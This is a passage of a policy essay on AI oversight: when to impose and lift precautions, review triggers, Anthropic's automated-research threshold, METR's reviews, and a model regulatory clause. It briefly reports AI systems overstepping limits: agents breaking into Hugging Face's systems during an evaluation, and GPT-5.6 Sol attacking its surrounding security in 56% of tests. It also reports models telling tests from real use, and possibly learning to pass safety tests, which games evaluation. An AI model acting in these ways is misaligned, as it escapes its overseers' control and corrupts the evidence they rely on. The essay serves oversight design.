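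*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found a related pattern without any regime shifts. People overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to more reliable ones. They treated very weak signals as if these were twice as strong as they really were. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed the same pattern, so it isn't confined to students in low-stakes experiments.

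Quarterly capability scores fall near the middle of Massey and Wu's range, so neither mistake should dominate. After a break, each score in the earlier example adds an average of 0.78 to the log odds. A ball drawn in their experiment adds an average of 0.08 with the 60/40 urns, 0.55 with the 75/25 urns and 1.76 with the 90/10 urns. One break in 16 quarters means a 6% chance per quarter, which is also between their extremes.

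Near a test's ceiling, even a record score is weak evidence of an abrupt change in capabilities, and overseers can easily overreact to it. A model breaking into well-protected software unaided is much stronger evidence, and overseers are more likely to underreact to it, especially when training methods are changing quickly. Unlike the students, evaluators also have to estimate how reliable their signals are and how often abrupt changes occur. Writing down both estimates before seeing a result makes them harder to neglect.

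### The case for acting early

Waiting may not produce the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. Overseers would then get their evidence from the harm they wanted to prevent. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

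Ecologists who look for signs of ecosystem collapse reason the same way. *Early warning signals* (2013) notes that many false alarms may be acceptable if missing a catastrophic shift would do more harm.

OpenAI acted on a suspicion when it restricted internal use of its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model with such capabilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer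 committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had indeed reached the critical level. Waiting for that conclusion would have meant 25 more days of work under weaker controls. The suspicion about Astra caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after other AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. One correct suspicion is also too little evidence to tell how often such suspicions are wrong.

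Larger precautions require giving up more. In Gan's scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats its normal development path while continuing that research. Its risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive no value for the first two years and lose 13% of what they would have received over five years. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it.

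In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose a compromise between stopping a technology and waiting for more evidence. The regulator caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, whether from use or simply with time. Scaling up slowly preserves the option of stopping if the evidence turns out to be bad. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed outcome when the company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. A company that stays below the cap does so to keep its own options open, which also benefits society. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe and limit the technology's scale, which is harder for training inside a company than for public release.

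### Temporary measures and when to lift them

An overseer can reasonably lift a precaution if new evidence has lowered the probability of a break, or if better safeguards have reduced the loss a break would cause and so raised the threshold for acting. OpenAI relied on the second reason with Astra. Although the evidence of dangerous capability had grown stronger, the company restarted a large training run on 28 August because its new security requirements were in place.

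| Measure | Main cost | Main weakness | What would justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing | Staff time and computing power | Models may behave differently in tests | Results that bring the probability of a break below the threshold |
| Short delay | Users wait and rivals gain ground | Achieves little unless someone uses the time | The awaited test result or safeguard has arrived and is good enough |
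| Staged release | Some legitimate users wait | Early users may not resemble later ones | Few incidents in enough use, plus successful attack tests |
| Pause in training | Slower research | Released models remain in use | New controls have withstood attempts to break them |

Extra testing is usually the easiest measure to reverse, but it should delay a decision only if the result could change that decision. Suppose an overseer takes a precaution when the probability of a break exceeds 10%, and a reassuring test result is four times as probable without a break as with one. If the probability of a break starts at 20%, a reassuring result would lower it to 6%, and the overseer could lift the precaution. If it starts at 60%, the same result would lower it only to 27%. The overseer should then keep the precaution whatever the test shows, and has no reason to wait for the result before imposing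 it.

A short delay needs a stated purpose and an end date. If the overseer is waiting for a safeguard, someone has to be building it. The overseer should have to justify any extension past the end date, because a temporary delay can otherwise become permanent by default.

Staged release limits harm while evidence from real use comes in. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying customers would get access within days. OpenAI restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

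How fast the stages should grow depends on how many incidents the overseer can tolerate. If n uses pass without a serious incident, the overseer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many uses, up to 3k incidents are still plausible, so doubling the uses could bring six incidents and a tenfold expansion could bring 30. Stages only a few days apart also leave little time for incident reports to arrive.

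A clean record among trusted testers is better evidence about accidents than about misuse, because the testers aren't trying to cause harm. To assess misuse, the overseer needs to test the model with deliberate attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, someone who made 20 against Astra would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone would not justify wider access, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

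The hardest precautions to lift are those against a model acting on its own. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried to in none. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may teach models to do well on the tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Until better methods exist, an overseer has firmer grounds for ending a pause if outsiders have tried to defeat the controls and failed than if the model has merely behaved well.

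The overseer should also lift a precaution at a lower probability than the one that triggered it. Otherwise small random changes in the scores could switch it on and off every few months. In the quarterly example, imposing the precaution at 10% and lifting it at 5% would keep it in place about one quarter longer after a false alarm.

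## Writing thresholds and review schedules that keep up

Overseers can impose a precaution quickly, but the thresholds for doing so often stay in place for years, and somebody has to notice when they go out of date. The usual safeguard is a review on a fixed date. Suppose an overseer reviews its thresholds once a year and the capability trend breaks on a random day. The next review is then six months away on average. If the capability doubles every four months after the break, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in those six months.

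Because growth compounds, a longer wait for review adds more growth than an equally shorter one avoids. With annual reviews, a break just after a review goes unexamined for a full year, during which the ability grows eightfold. Averaged over all possible dates for the break, the ability grows by a factor of 3.4 before the next review. With a review every six months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 over the average wait and 2.8 over the longest. With quarterly reviews, those factors are 1.3 and 1.7. Four months of drafting and consultation on a new rule would then double every figure.

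### What can set off a review

A rule can also require a review when something happens. The table shows what each kind of trigger is good for.

| Trigger | Breaks it catches | Breaks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Every kind in the end, including changes nobody thought to measure | None for good, but it can be a full interval late |
| Capability score | Jumps and speed-ups in the ability tested | Changes in other abilities or above the test's ceiling |
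| Training compute | Gains from larger training runs, before training starts | Gains from better algorithms or more computing per answer |
| Pace of progress | Lasting speed-ups | One-off jumps, and speed-ups too recent to show in a trend |
| Each new model | Jumps that arrive with a release | Gains between releases, and many small steps |
| Incident | Dangers the tests overlooked | Changes that have not yet done visible harm |

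Training compute is useful for setting thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But as algorithms improve, models of the kind a fixed compute threshold was meant to cover can be trained with less compute and fall below it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer can match a model that once needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25. If a break in the trend raises the gain to ninefold a year, about 1.2 × 10^24 is enough after two years.

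Reviewing each new model keeps pace with developers, since more releases mean more reviews. But an exemption for minor updates can let large gains go unreviewed. If a developer may skip the review whenever a model scores less than 4 points above its predecessor, ten updates of 3 points each add up to 30 points without a review. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full review prevents this.

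Incidents alone are a poor trigger for reviews of rare harms. Suppose an abrupt change in capabilities triples the rate of serious accidents, from one every six years to one every two. A review triggered by the first accident would come two years after the change on average, compared with six months for an annual review, and only after an accident had happened.

It is sensible to hold a review on a fixed date or when another trigger fires, whichever comes first. If the other triggers catch 80% of breaks within a month and the annual review catches the rest, the average wait falls from six months to two at most. The fixed date still matters because people chose the other triggers under the old regime, with its dangers in mind.

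### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which METR calls an early warning threshold, shows how hard it is to write a trigger based on the pace of progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, either of two conditions meets the threshold. One is that the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of progress that probably stems from "the automation of AI R&D".

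The policy defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares that rate with both the rate it would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed" (over at least three model generations), in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to more staff or computing power, so that the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

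A footnote defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate makes it 81-fold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's threshold were looser. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents, gives an older threshold of automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". According to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the February 2026 version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

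A threshold defined as a doubling of the rate of progress depends on the baseline. On the ECI, progress ran at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. Doubling the slower rate gives 16.6 points a year, which the industry had nearly reached by 2025. If the faster rate counts as progress made without much help from AI, the threshold is 31. The higher threshold is reasonable because a threshold for automated research shouldn't be triggered by companies buying more chips. But every speed-up that Anthropic attributes to causes other than AI's help, and that lasts three generations, raises the threshold for the next one.

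METR has reviewed Anthropic's case twice. The first review covered the February report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR objected to the size, wording and coarse answer options of the staff survey behind this claim, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field. METR asked for better surveys and more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the finished models do.

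In August, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, and that research was going significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, but it still rated the risk as low and the threshold as not met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025.

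The private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, described a result closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes it as finding it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

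In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it yet.

More careful measurement could not have settled the matter. METR's later estimate for October is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are about normal on a logarithmic scale, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. With a yes-or-no threshold, someone has to round that 40% down to "not met". The exact figure would hardly matter to an overseer who acts at a 10% chance, as in the earlier example.

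Five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its answer. In its 10 November filing for its stock market listing, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling.

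The words "or expect" may be the most useful in the policy, because benchmarks record research that has already happened. Anthropic concedes in its filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A threshold based only on benchmarks would repeat that failure. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a score, and Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Readers don't know which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

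Even with this wording, 118 days passed between the date the August report covers and the determination. An ability that doubles every four months would have almost doubled in that time. METR accounts for part of the delay, but it had access to the data only from 12 August to 29 October.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to complete ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. It will report on all this and have at least one outside party review the reports. The policy sets a higher standard for the industry as a whole, which includes a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the models to cause catastrophe. Anthropic writes that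 it "cannot commit" to meeting that standard alone.

Anthropic had earlier handled the same kind of doubt more simply. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold then in force. It promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. This let the company start the extra work without first settling where the threshold was. In the July policy, Anthropic similarly writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences.

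### Update provisions in company frameworks and law

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table compares the provisions of Anthropic's framework with those of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The dates are for the versions compared.

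| Text | Regular review | What else calls for a review or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports at intervals, policy revised "continually" | New information about the risks of a single model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Framework at least once a year | Each new frontier model, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Framework at least once a year | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate |
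| EU code, July 2025 | Framework at least once a year, reports on the most capable models generally every six months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework or a report is no longer adequate, or a serious incident |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework at least once a year, summaries of risks from internal use every three months unless the developer sets another schedule | Each new frontier model, or a critical safety incident |

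A yearly review is thus the common minimum, which alone would leave the average wait of six months. The rules for holding a review early differ in how much they leave to judgment. "Reasonable grounds" can cover any kind of break, including one nobody foresaw, but the developer normally decides first whether the grounds exist. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, used more fixed triggers. The company aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency would have brought the next test forward automatically, as long as the company's measure of effective compute captured it.

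Incident reports are due much sooner than scheduled reviews. Under the EU code, a developer has between two and 15 days to make its first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither reports nor reviews guarantee that the rules will change. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Starting in 2027, a state department must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any change.

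OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a threshold based on the pace of progress. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's highest level for self-improving AI is to bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Because this baseline is fixed, it can't drift upward as Anthropic's can. But OpenAI requires a fivefold speedup and Anthropic only a twofold one, so the same acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall far short of OpenAI's highest. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, at which every researcher in effect gains a capable assistant. A regulator that wanted to compare the companies would need its own definition.

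### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring a developer with a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

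Under this rule, each much stronger model triggers a temporary restriction at the point where feedback could turn a jump in abilities into a lasting speed-up. The proposed 60 to 90 days is also realistic. METR had access to Anthropic's data for 78 days, so one thorough assessment takes about that long. If abilities double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 during the wait, and by less if the wait itself slows research.

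"Much stronger" is hard to define. Anthropic's August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which the company doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the ECI, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A rule based on the ECI would have let Model 2 start work on its successor immediately, while a rule based on the research test might have required a wait. A developer could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the rule compared each model with the last one that had waited.

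Some objections are political. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small developers can. But the wait would mainly affect the leading developers, since few others have models strong enough to trigger it.

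Another objection is that the plan depends on everyone taking part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October filing that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The reason given in Anthropic's policy is that if careful developers stop and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That is a fair argument for a law over a promise, but any developer can also use it to put off any precaution.

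The wait can be too short as well as too long. If it ends automatically after 90 days and the assessment finds a problem on day 80, only ten days remain to fix it. If nobody has tests ready, the 90 days pass and the model is put into use unchanged. A law would have to state what must be done during the wait and what happens if it isn't done.

### Planned adaptation elsewhere

Regulators in other fields have long had the problem of rules that stay in force after the knowledge behind them is out of date. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental programmes to see how often agencies update existing rules as knowledge improves, and found five that tried to do so routinely. These programmes revised rules when relevant knowledge appeared and also took steps to produce that knowledge, a combination the paper calls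 planned adaptation. The practice was rare, but examples included air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. A 2016 conference, described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018), applied the idea to driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

AI rules most often leave out a requirement to produce the knowledge that reviews depend on. A review date is of little use if the reviewers have only the developer's survey to go on. Drug regulators can require a company to run further studies after approval, because trials with a few thousand patients may miss a rare side effect. AI rules could similarly require a developer to run agreed tests on its internal models and hand over the results before each review.

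US air pollution law shows that a required review date can help even when the agency misses it. Since 1977, the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years. For fine particles and dust, the agency finished reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, so the gaps were six to ten years. The 1997 decision came only after the American Lung Association had sued. Still, the reviews led to stricter limits over time. The legal deadline also gave citizens grounds to sue when reviews were late, and without that the delays would probably have been longer.

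This approach has a limit when applied to AI. The effect of soot on the lungs doesn't change between reviews, so a late review only means that people breathe dirty air for longer than they should. But an AI ability that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years.

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules, so the investigators have no rules of their own to defend. When they recommend a change, the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. METR plays a similar role to the investigators when it reviews Anthropic, but no one has to respond to its reviews by a deadline, and Anthropic can redact the evidence.

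### When flexible rules give way

An overseer that can revise a rule can loosen it as well as tighten it. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed its hourly limit for ozone from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million, and it did not adopt a stricter standard until 1997. Company frameworks are more vulnerable to loosening, because the people who revise the rules work for the company that the rules constrain.

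Anthropic's log of changes records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, effective in October, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to draw out a model's full ability. The reason is sensible, and METR's experience supports it, but the change doubled the time that an abrupt change in capabilities could go unexamined. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up earlier that year.

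The larger example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Until then, Anthropic had committed to bringing the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under the May 2025 version, if the company could not put a required safeguard in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to everyone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people, and pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had asked to be held to it.

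GovAI, a research organisation, on balance favours being honest about constraints over keeping "commitments that won't be followed in practice". Mowshowitz would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because deciding in advance is meant to guard against excuses made in a rush to release. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since nobody will dare to write a strict rule that can never be relaxed. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending.

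That last distinction seems right, and it is easy to write down. These policies already change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Some of the changes tightened oversight. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews. But if a company rewrites a threshold just as a model approaches it, outsiders can't tell whether the change is an honest update or an excuse. Most excuses would become pointless if a loosened rule could take effect only after the pending decision was made and an outside reviewer had commented, though most honest updates would be delayed by a few weeks. Tightened rules need no such delay. Because this tends to make the rules stricter over time, strict measures should also expire unless someone makes the case for keeping them.

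### A model clause

The following clause puts these pieces together for an overseer with legal powers over developers. The figures are illustrative.

1. Trigger. The overseer opens a review when (a) a model scores five points above the highest ECI score considered at the last review, (b) the overseer puts the chance that AI progress is at least 1.5 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 above 10%, (c) a serious incident occurs of a kind that the last review did not consider, or (d) six months have passed since the last review. Developers report the scores of internal models within a week of giving staff access to them.
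2. Interim measure. Under (a), (b) or (c), the developer at once stops using the model concerned to design or train its successors, except for safety research, and logs all other internal use. Under (b), this applies to its most capable model.
3. Deadline. Within 60 days the overseer publishes a decision to keep, tighten or loosen the rule, with reasons. A reviewer whom the developer neither chooses nor pays sees the unredacted evidence and comments on it. A looser rule applies only to later models.
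4. Expiry. The interim measure ends with the decision, or after 90 days if there is none. The overseer may renew it once, for 60 days, by naming the test or safeguard that is still missing. Both clocks stop while the developer withholds evidence. The figures in this clause expire after a year, and until the overseer adopts new ones, every new frontier model triggers a review.

Trigger (b) specifies fixed years so that the baseline can't rise over time. It uses 1.5 rather than 2 because it only opens a review and imposes a measure that expires automatically. The 10% is the action threshold calculated earlier for one set of costs, and an overseer with different costs should change it. For automated research, trigger (a) should also specify a test of that ability, or it would miss a system like Model 2.

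The time limits on measures pause while evidence is missing, because a developer could otherwise benefit by stalling until a measure expired. When the figures expire, a stricter rule replaces them, which gives both the overseer and the developers a reason to set new figures on time.

Under (b), Anthropic would have had to open a review by 12 August, when METR gained access to the data and the company's own central estimate was already just under 2. The decision would have been due by 11 October, a month before Anthropic announced its determination. The restriction on using its most capable model to build successors would have applied during the two months of review, and would have hindered the company's research to an extent that nobody outside it can estimate.

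The clause also works only up to a certain pace of progress. When the ECI rises by 15.5 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months, which leaves time for a 60-day review and a break before the next. At twice that pace, it takes 59 days, so each review would still be open when the next one began. The interim measure would then apply to nearly every new model for nearly all of its useful life. To avoid this, an overseer has to shorten the reviews, which means hiring evaluators and building tests before the pace doubles.
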